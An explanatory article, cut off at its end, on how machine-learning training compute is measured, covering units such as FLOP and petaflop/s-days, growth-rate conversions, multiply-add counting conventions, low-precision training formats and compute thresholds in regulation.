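# Tracking compute trends in machine learning: data sources, units and the pitfalls of comparing training runs across years

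## What is training compute, and why do researchers track it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The first machine learning systems of the 1950s took tens of thousands of FLOP. Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI, took about 5×10^26, according to Epoch AI, a research group that maintains public datasets of AI models. Epoch AI lists this as the largest known training run. Researchers use training compute as the standard measure of an AI system's scale. Many developers do not publish it, so most figures are estimates, and the people who make them do not all count the same things.

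### Training a model and running it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large number of numeric values, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Training means finding good values for the parameters.

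A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number of tokens in a text depends on the software that splits it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Anyone who mistook the word count for the token count would underestimate the training data, and therefore the compute, by about 30%.

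Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a repeated cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and compares its predictions with the right answers. The size of the error is called the loss. For a language model, the right answer is the next token in the text. In the backward pass, the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts the parameter accordingly. One complete trip through the training data is an epoch. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, went through 1.2 million images 90 times, according to OpenAI. It therefore processed 108 million images in total, and this total determines the compute.

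Running a finished model, which the field calls inference, needs only the forward pass, while training also needs the backward pass. For the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives approximate figures of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference about 2. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^10 × 2×10^11 = 1.2×10^22 FLOP. Producing an answer of 1,000 tokens with that model takes about 2 × 10^10 × 10^3 = 2×10^13 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as some 600 million such answers. Training compute excludes all the inference done for users after release.

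### Work and speed

A FLOP is a unit of computational work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. The distance a car has travelled cannot be worked out from its top speed alone. The calculation also requires the hours driven and an estimate of how close the car stayed to top speed.

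Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip with a rated speed of 312×10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). Even at its full rated speed, which real runs do not reach, one A100 would need about 50,000 years to perform the computation in Grok 4's training run.

The word "compute" can cause confusion. It can mean the operations in a training run, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, points out that it can also mean the speed of a processor or the hardware itself.

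### Why the charts have a logarithmic axis

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) charts the training compute of 121 models from 1952 to 2022. Its trend lines run from about 3×10^4 FLOP to about 8×10^23. Only a handful of recent models would be visible on a linear axis covering that range. If the axis were one metre tall, with 8×10^23 FLOP at the top, a model trained with 10^21 FLOP would sit about a millimetre above zero. A model trained with 2×10^14 FLOP, the trend's level around 2010, would sit a quarter of a nanometre above zero, roughly the width of an atom.

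A logarithmic axis gives the same height to every multiplication by ten, that is, to every order of magnitude (OOM). It also turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. MathBench, a teaching site of the University of Maryland, explains this with bacteria. A colony that doubles at each step adds one cell, then two, then four, and its curve bends ever more steeply upward. The logarithm of the count rises by the same amount at every step. In symbols, if compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years

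C(t) = C₀ · g^t, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t · log₁₀ g.

The right-hand equation describes a line whose slope is log₁₀ g. To estimate a growth rate, analysts take the logarithm of each model's compute, plot it against publication date and fit a line, a procedure called log-linear regression.

The slope describes the field as a whole, and individual models can lie far from the trend line. Sevilla and colleagues found a slope of 0.7 OOM per year for 98 models from 2010 to 2022. Publication date explained 70% of the variance in the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.70). A model half an OOM above the line used about three times the compute typical for its date.

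The assumption that growth is steady may not hold. Epoch AI compared a straight line with bent, broken and hyperbolic curves for models released up to May 2024. No alternative did robustly better across notable models, which are those that meet Epoch AI's criteria of citations, performance, use or historical importance. But for models in the top 10 by compute at their release, a line with a break around 2018 fitted clearly better than an unbroken one.

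On a logarithmic scale, overestimating every training run's compute by the same factor moves the whole trend line up but doesn't change the growth rate. If that factor drifts over the years, the slope changes and the estimated growth rate is wrong, even though no single estimate looks absurd.

### One growth rate in three forms

Authors report the same slope in different ways. Some give the yearly growth factor g, some give OOM per year, and some give a doubling time. The conversions are:

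- OOM per year = log₁₀ g
- doubling time in months = 12 · log 2 / log g

The doubling time is the number of months T in which compute grows by a factor of two. Solving g^(T/12) = 2, where g is the annual growth factor, gives T = 12 log 2 / log g. The logarithms can have any base, provided it is the same for both.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models (the top 5) has grown 5× a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so the slope is 0.7 OOM per year. The doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 = 5.2 months. The table applies the same formulas to other rates.

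| What is growing | Factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in OpenAI's 2018 sample, from 2012 | 11.5× | 1.06 | 3.4 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models (top 5), since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 20.9 months |
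| Moore's law, as a doubling every two years | 1.41× | 0.15 | 24 months |

These conversions are easy to get wrong. Growth of 5× a year is an increase of 400%, not 500%. Rounding a slope can also noticeably change the doubling time it implies. For the decades before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2 OOM per year and a doubling time of 21.3 months, but 0.2 converts to 18 months, and the slope that matches 21.3 months is 0.17. Doubling times also make large differences look small. Doubling times of 6 months and 5.2 months seem close, but they correspond to growth of 4× and 5× a year, and after ten years the faster trend is ahead by a factor of more than nine.

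Projections of training compute depend on the number of years covered as well as the growth rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects in one place that the largest models' training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that growth of 5× a year until 2030 would increase it roughly 3,000-fold. Growing 5× a year gives a 125-fold increase over three years and a 3,125-fold increase over five, so the two projections may well use the same growth rate and differ only in their starting year.

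### What a scaling law says

Growth in training compute matters mainly because it goes with better models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a basic form in which the loss falls toward a floor as compute C grows: L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α). L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, and the exponent α governs how fast the loss falls. The exponent is small for language models. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curves without a floor, found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 if data are plentiful. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute, used in the best way, multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89. Each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase in compute. These formulas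 summarise experiments over a certain range of sizes, and no theorem guarantees that they hold beyond it.

### Why count compute per model?

*AI and Compute*, a post OpenAI published in May 2018, did much to establish the practice of charting compute model by model. It reported a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI named three factors that drive AI progress: better algorithms, data, and training compute. Compute is easier to track than the other two because it can be expressed as a number.

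Researchers could have tracked chip speed or the capacity of the largest data centre instead, but OpenAI argued that the compute used to train a single model was "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". Chip speed alone misses most of the growth in compute between 2012 and 2016. By OpenAI's account, most results from 2012 to 2014 used 1 to 8 graphics chips rated at 1–2×10^12 FLOP/s each, while the large results of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 chips rated at 5–10×10^12 FLOP/s each. At the upper end of those ranges, the chips became five times faster and their number rose more than twelvefold, as researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and their employers kept paying for them.

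Data-centre capacity has the opposite fault of including too much. In 2018, developers could not spread one training run over unlimited hardware, so a larger data centre did not necessarily lead to a larger model. Most neural-network computing at the time also went to inference, so a company could double its capacity to serve more customers without training anything larger.

Later work has largely confirmed the correlation with capability that was expected in 2018. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' general capability and finds that it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, the study compares models that share a training recipe, because recipes differ a great deal. OpenAI listed important results that took little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. A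 petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP, so this is 0.089 × 8.64×10^19 = 7.7×10^18 FLOP. An earlier translation system in the same post took nearly 900 times as much.

More recently, developers have made growing gains by refining models after the main training phase and by letting them compute for longer before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Training compute remains a good guide to capability among models of similar design and date, but it is much less reliable for comparing models across designs and years.

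### What the numbers are for

Forecasters extend the fitted line to estimate how much compute future models will use. Epoch AI tested this method on past models, starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model, which used 3×10^23 FLOP. If compute had grown 4× a year from there, the largest model by December 2023 would have used 4×10^25 FLOP, and at 5× a year it would have used 8×10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that month, used an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, which is between the two predictions. Forecasters can also extrapolate the number of models above a given level of compute. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

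Compute figures also help economists and computer scientists work out what causes progress. Developers adopted better algorithms in the same years in which they bought more chips, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that these effects are inherently linked, because some algorithmic improvements help far more at large scale. The study uses the growth in notable models' compute, 4.1× a year, to convert gains that depend on scale into gains per year. Its extrapolations suggest that two such innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, an error in the compute trend carries over into estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

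Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which developers have special duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute because developers can estimate the figure before training begins and can rarely lower it without producing a weaker model. They also call it a crude proxy for risk, suitable for identifying models that deserve a closer look but not for deciding what their developers must then do.

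## What does one FLOP count, and how do the different units convert?

Published compute figures come in several units, and authors often give different units the same name. A reader who misreads the unit can be off by a factor of two, or can mistake a machine's speed for the total compute used in a training run.

### FLOP, FLOPs and FLOPS

Many authors write FLOPs for the plural of FLOP and FLOPS for floating-point operations per second. Others use either spelling for either meaning, so only the context shows whether a figure is a number of operations or a speed. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Compression* (2019) defines its measure as "floating point operations per second (FLOPs)", but the formula that follows counts the operations for one image and has no time term.

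The appendix to OpenAI's 2018 post has both meanings in a single calculation. Two GTX 580 graphics chips trained AlexNet for five to six days. OpenAI multiplied the two chips by 1.58×10^−3 "PF" per chip, 5.5 days and a utilization of 0.33 (the share of rated speed that the chips achieved), and gave the answer as 500 "PF". The first PF is a speed of 1.58×10^12 FLOP/s, and the second is a total of 5×10^17 FLOP. With the units written out, the calculation is:

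2 × 1.58×10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 s/day × 0.33 = 5.0×10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's version omits the number of seconds in a day, so multiplying the printed numbers gives the total in petaflop/s-days, 0.0057. Elsewhere in the same appendix, "TFLOPS" means the speed of a chip, while "GFLOPS" means the number of multiply-adds for one image.

The habit persists in recent work. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) puts the training of a frontier model at "tens to hundreds of yottaflops". Yotta means 10^24, so this is roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

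### Does a multiply-add count as one or two?

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products to a running total. A unit with I inputs performs I multiplications and I − 1 additions, or 2I − 1 FLOP. Modern chips can perform a multiplication and the addition after it as one instruction, called a fused multiply-add (FMA). Counting FMAs therefore gives about half the total you get by counting multiplications and additions separately.

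*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the ResNet family of image-recognition networks, counts each multiply-add as one operation. It reports "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)" per image for its 34-layer network, which is 7.2×10^9 FLOP if the multiplication and addition are counted separately. The network takes 18% as much computation as the older VGG-19 under either convention, so comparisons within the paper are unaffected. But if someone copies the 3.6 billion figure into a table that counts multiplications and additions separately, the entry will be half what it should be.

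Two papers can both report FLOPs for the same layer and differ by a factor of two. For example, one layer of the 34-layer ResNet applies 64 filters, each covering 3×3 points, to a grid of 56×56 points with 64 values at each. The FLOPs formula in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Compression* gives (3×3×64 + 1) × 64 × 56 × 56 = 1.16×10^8. The FLOPs formula in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) is the same but with a 2 in front, which gives 2.32×10^8.

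Software tools also differ in how they count operations. In a study of chip utilization for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn compared several tools that count the operations in a model. Three, fvcore, ptflops and pthflops, appeared to count a multiply-add as one operation, while Nvidia's profiler counted two. Nvidia also counts two when it rates its chips. Its definition of peak speed, quoted by Hobbhahn, multiplies the number of processing cores by the clock frequency and then by two, because each core can do a multiplication and an addition at once.

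Mixing the conventions gives wrong results that look plausible. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of its chips' rated speed. An engineer who measures the run with fvcore, which counts each multiply-add as one FLOP, and compares the result with the rated speed, which counts it as two, would report 20%, which is low but believable. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two FLOP per multiply-add so that its figures match chip specifications.

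Readers can often tell which convention a source uses by checking its figure for a familiar model. If a table lists the 34-layer ResNet at 3.6 billion, the unit is multiply-adds. For a language model, a training total near 6 × parameters × tokens is in FLOP, and one near 3 × parameters × tokens is probably in multiply-adds.

### The ResNet calculation

OpenAI's estimate for the largest ResNet, with 152 layers, shows the conversion in use:

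11.4×10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2×10^6 images × 128 epochs = 1.05×10^19 FLOP

The factor of 2 converts multiply-adds to FLOP, and the factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" lists 11.3×10^9 multiply-adds for this network, a difference of less than 1%.

The 128 epochs follow from the training schedule. He et al. trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or 1.536×10^8 images in total, which is 128 passes through 1.2 million images. Their training set actually had 1.28 million images, so the true number of passes was 120, but this doesn't change the total number of images processed or the compute.

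Dividing 1.05×10^19 by 8.64×10^19 gives 0.12 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI rounded the total to "10,000 PF" and printed 0.117, about 4% below the full product.

Someone who took the word "FLOPs" in the ResNet paper literally would leave out the factor of 2 and get 5.3×10^18 FLOP. Someone who doubled a figure that already counted both operations would get 2.1×10^19. The two results differ by a factor of four, but either error would be easy to miss because OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two to three.

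### The petaflop/s-day

A petaflop/s-day is a speed multiplied by a time, like a kilowatt-hour, and equals 8.64×10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's footnote also describes it as "about 10^20 operations", and Epoch AI's guide gives it as 10^20 FLOP.

Rounding a petaflop/s-day up from 8.64×10^19 to 10^20 FLOP adds 16%. For the ResNet, this turns 1.05×10^19 FLOP into 1.22×10^19. The error is small compared with the other uncertainties in most estimates, but it can matter near a legal limit. A run of 9×10^24 FLOP is 104,167 petaflop/s-days. Converting that back at 10^20 FLOP each gives 1.04×10^25, above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

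The name "petaflop/s-day" also causes errors. Epoch AI's guide writes "petaflops-day", and many authors drop the "per second". If "petaflop" means a number of operations, "petaflop day" is meaningless, so the reader has to supply the missing "/s". The unit has also become less convenient as models have grown. According to Epoch AI, reports of training runs on the scale of petaflop/s-days began around 2016. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

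### Converting to FLOP

The table lists the most common units. The last three rows depend on the chip, the number format and the utilization. They use a utilization of 33% for the GTX 580, as OpenAI did, and 30% for the others.

| Unit | What it measures | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add (also MAC, multadd, FMA) | Work | 2 FLOP |
| "PF" or "petaflop" given as a total | Work | 10^15 FLOP |
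| "Yottaflop" given as a total | Work | 10^24 FLOP |
| "TFLOPS" in a chip's specification | Speed | 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Petaflop/s-day | Work | 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64×10^19 FLOP |
| Petaflop/s-year (365 days) | Work | 365 × 8.64×10^19 = 3.15×10^22 FLOP |
| GTX 580-hour, 32-bit | Work | 1.58×10^12 × 3,600 × 0.33 = 1.9×10^15 FLOP |
| V100-hour, 16-bit | Work | 1.25×10^14 × 3,600 × 0.3 = 1.35×10^17 FLOP |
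| A100-hour, 16-bit | Work | 3.12×10^14 × 3,600 × 0.3 = 3.4×10^17 FLOP |

A chip-hour has no fixed value in FLOP, so the number of GPU-hours alone is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* documentation gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model that took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. That is 60,000 V100-hours, which at 1.35×10^17 FLOP per hour comes to 8.1×10^21 FLOP. AlexNet used two much slower chips for 5.5 days, or 264 chip-hours. ImageGPT therefore took about 230 times as many chip-hours as AlexNet but some 16,000 times as much compute.

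Epoch AI had to assume that ImageGPT's developers used 16-bit numbers, and the hardware's peak speed would be different for another format. The number format also raises the question of what counts as one FLOP.

### Operations on shorter numbers

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean fewer possible values. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns, while a 4-bit format has 16. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

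To make such a coarse format usable, the chip stores numbers in small blocks. The numbers in each block share a scale factor that stretches or shrinks the eight magnitudes to fit the data. The MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 numbers, while Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and a more precise scale factor.

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory, and chips can process them faster. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Blackwell chips perform 8-bit operations at twice the speed of BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training. 4-bit operations run at four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

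The main datasets ignore differences in number format. OpenAI counted any addition or multiplication as one operation "regardless of numerical precision", and admitted that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for number format. If an older model was trained with integer arithmetic, and so used no floating-point operations, Epoch AI counts the integer operations instead.

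Under this convention, a run of 10^25 FLOP gets the same entry whether it uses 4-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. If every operation in the 4-bit run used that format at full speed, the run would need a quarter or a sixth of the chip time of the 16-bit run.

### Measures of hardware that account for the format

US export controls on AI chips take the opposite approach. They rely on a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which weights a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

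TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-adds per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 in the TPP formula counts each multiply-add as two operations, as chip makers do. The A100's 16-bit speed of 312×10^12 FLOP/s is 156 trillion multiply-adds per second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The October 2023 version of the rules set its main threshold at 4,800. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed specifically to comply with thresholds of this kind.

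If a chip's speed doubles whenever the bit length halves, its TPP is the same in every format. Blackwell's GB200 follows this pattern. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, so its TPP relative to 16-bit operation is 2 × 8/16 = 1 and 4 × 4/16 = 1. The GB300, also a Blackwell chip, runs six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so its 4-bit TPP is 6 × 4/16 = 1.5 times its 16-bit TPP. Under the rules, a chip's TPP is the highest value across formats.

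TPP describes a chip, and no law applies it to a training run. One could adapt it to training runs by multiplying each operation by its bit length and dividing by 16. A 4-bit operation would then count as a quarter of a FLOP and an 8-bit operation as half a FLOP.

Epoch AI's data on hardware use another unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. ("Dense" excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers a reference chip more intuitive than a total in operations per second.

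Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents accounts for differences between chips that a simple count misses. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but that their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

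An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, so converting it to training compute requires a running time and a utilization. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2×10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second and half that for 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that trained for 90 days at 30% utilization would perform 10^5 × 2×10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8×10^6 s = 4.7×10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or 2.3×10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic. Because the unit is based on 8-bit speed, it does not reflect Blackwell chips' faster 4-bit operation.

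### How much quality does low precision cost?

Whether a 4-bit operation should count as a full FLOP depends largely on how much it contributes to the trained model. If a model trained in 4 bits were as good as one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations, it would be right for anyone interested in capability to count the two kinds of operation equally.

Training with 8-bit numbers is now common enough that Nvidia's researchers used it as the baseline for 4-bit training in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in each format. Each run took about 7×10^23 FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored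 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tasks, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a difference the researchers thought might be noise.

Nvidia has since trained a much larger model mainly in 4-bit arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6 × 55×10^9 × 20×10^12 = 6.6×10^24 FLOP.

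A full 16-bit run for comparison would have been very expensive. Nvidia instead copied the model at three points in training, switched each copy to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% above the copies' loss. This is weaker evidence than a complete second run would have given, because each copy began from weights that 4-bit training had produced.

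Later experiments did compare complete runs. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports losses of 2.286 in 4 bits and 2.267 in 16 bits for a 3-billion-parameter model, with average accuracy 0.10 percentage points lower in 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from earlier work and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gap was below 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

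Loss falls so slowly with compute that a gap of about 1% in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage gap in compute. With the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues, a 1% higher loss corresponds to dividing compute by 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.22, a cut of 18%. The last column of the table applies this formula to each result, including the best 4-bit combination that *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on a small model.

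| Source | Parameters and tokens | Compared with | Loss gap | Equivalent cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion, 10 trillion | 8-bit run | About 1.5% | 26% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 55 billion active, 20 trillion | Short 16-bit branches | Under 0.4% | Under 8% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion, 64 billion | 16-bit run | 0.84% | 15% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 billion, 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 1.2% | Under 21% |
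| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion in total, 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 0.81% | Under 15% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.43 billion, 12.8 billion | 16-bit run | 1.07% | 19% |

These equivalents are rough because the Kaplan curve has no term for irreducible loss. With one, the same gap would be a larger share of the loss that training can still remove. Even so, the results suggest that an operation in a 4-bit run contributes perhaps three quarters to nine tenths as much as one in a higher-precision run, whereas weighting operations by bit length would count it as a quarter.

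None of the large runs used 4 bits throughout. Nvidia kept about 16% of the main layers of its 12-billion-parameter model in 16 bits and found that training diverged, meaning the loss rose uncontrollably, when it converted them all to 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, with all its layers in 4 bits, also diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, which is a reason to distrust conclusions from short runs.

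### Does the penalty grow with scale?

Researchers disagree about how the cost of low precision changes as models grow. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions. They concluded that low precision acts as if the model had fewer parameters. In their scaling law, a model with N parameters trained at P bits behaves like one with

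N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a fitted constant. The cube reflects three parts of the model that they rounded: the weights, the intermediate results and the attention data. Since a larger N can make up for a smaller P, a developer can always buy back the lost quality with more parameters.

They then asked which precision gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, weighting compute by bit length as C = (6/16) · N · D · P, where D is the number of tokens. At 16 bits this is the usual 6ND. The best precision was 7 to 8 bits, regardless of the compute budget. They concluded that 16-bit training wastes bits and that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

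Estimates of the optimal precision changed within months. *QuEST* (2025) used a different training method and found that 4 bits was more efficient than any higher precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) added a term for handling scale factors to the compute formula, giving C = k(P + b)ND, and found that the most efficient precision rises with the amount of training data.

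Kim and colleagues challenged the assumption that more parameters or data can always compensate for rounding error. Their law adds two terms that do not change with model size, one for rounding in the forward pass and one for rounding in the backward pass. Suppose, for example, that a model has one weight, whose ideal value is 1/4, but the chip can store only whole numbers. The best available value is 0. With small enough steps, training keeps moving the underlying weight back and forth across the rounding boundary, and the stored value repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0. The average loss stays 1/8 above the loss at 0, however long training continues.

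Their law predicted the loss of held-out runs better than the leading alternative, with up to 11 times less squared error. It implies that the best precision rises with the budget, because the fixed penalty matters more as other sources of error shrink. If 4-bit training runs three times as fast as 16-bit training, the law predicts that 8 bits is the better choice for both passes from a budget of about 5×10^22 FLOP.

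That budget is in "BF16-equivalent FLOPs", a different unit from the FLOP that Epoch AI records. Kim and colleagues divide the number of operations in each format by that format's speed relative to 16-bit training, which they set at 1.8 for 8-bit training. A budget of 5×10^22 of their units therefore allows 1.8 × 5×10^22 = 9×10^22 FLOP in 8 bits, or 1.5×10^23 in 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues' C needs a similar correction because, at 8 bits, it is half the actual number of FLOP.

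Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with 6.6×10^24 FLOP, far above the point at which this law favors switching from 4 bits to higher precision. The largest models that Kim and colleagues trained had 0.9 billion parameters and at most 35.8 billion tokens, or about 2×10^20 FLOP, so the recommendation extrapolates far beyond their data. Nvidia reports a smaller gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra than for its smaller models. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also found that the gap narrows as compute grows but does not vanish. Results from larger runs so far suggest a modest penalty that does not grow with compute, though nobody has published a full 16-bit comparison at the scale of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

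### Should compute figures be weighted?

The best reason to weight operations by bit width is that a 4-bit operation needs much less chip time than a 16-bit one, but an unweighted count treats them as equal. A company that moved its training from 16 to 4 bits could report several times as much compute from the same data centre in the same number of days, and readers could mistake the increase for investment in hardware. Weighted figures are more informative for questions about spending, energy or the number of chips a run occupied.

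*The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post written partly in verse on the forum LessWrong, goes further, calling the FLOP too narrow a unit to compare a 2-bit operation with a 64-bit one. It proposes measuring how much information a computation's outputs carry about its inputs, in bits per second. This measure would also work for noisy and unconventional hardware, but developers do not publish such figures, and nobody could reconstruct them for past models.

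Weighting operations by bit length is more practical, but it poorly reflects how much each operation contributes to training. Nvidia's researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4 and NVFP4, and the MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. Both are 4-bit formats, so weighting by bit length would count their operations equally. Including scale factors, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5, but this gap is too small to explain the difference in tokens.

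It is also hard to decide which format an operation is in. On Blackwell chips, a 4-bit multiply-add takes 4-bit inputs but adds up the products at higher precision. A "4-bit" training run also contains many operations in longer formats. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests 4-bit formats intended for Huawei's chips and applies them to about 75% of the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. If compute divides in the same proportion and the rest is in 16 bits, the average weight is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.44, rather than 0.25. The experiments only emulated 4-bit arithmetic on hardware working in longer formats, so it is unclear whether their 4-bit operations should get a weight below 1.

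Only a few technical reports give this level of detail, so Epoch AI often has to infer the number format from the year and the developer. MedBERT's developers, for example, did not report the precision they used to train the medical language model, or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI notes that this missing information could change an estimate by a factor of four. The uncertainty affects estimates based on chip time, but not those based on counting operations unless the operations are weighted by precision.

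Discounting operations in short formats would create a loophole in legal compute thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, all in 4 bits. If each operation were weighted by its bit length relative to 16 bits, the run would count as 5×10^24 FLOP, half the European Union's threshold. But if training in 4 bits reduces effective compute by around 20%, as several of the experiments suggest, the model would be about as good as one trained with 1.6×10^25 FLOP in 16 bits, which is above the threshold. The weighting would therefore understate the run's effective compute by a factor of about three, whereas counting all operations equally would overstate it by about 25%.

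The case for counting FLOP equally across number formats is therefore strong when training compute is used as a proxy for capability, at least down to 4 bits. It would weaken if developers moved to formats with a much larger penalty. Users who care about cost can apply their own weights if they know the raw FLOP count and the formats used, and Epoch AI records a number format separately from the compute figure. A figure published only in weighted units is harder to use, because recovering the raw count requires the exact weights and the share of operations in each format.

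## How is training compute estimated by counting operations?

If a developer publishes a model's architecture and the amount of data it processed, anyone can work out the training compute by hand. Epoch AI prefers this method to estimates from chip time, which usually need a guess at utilization. For language models, the calculation usually reduces to the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

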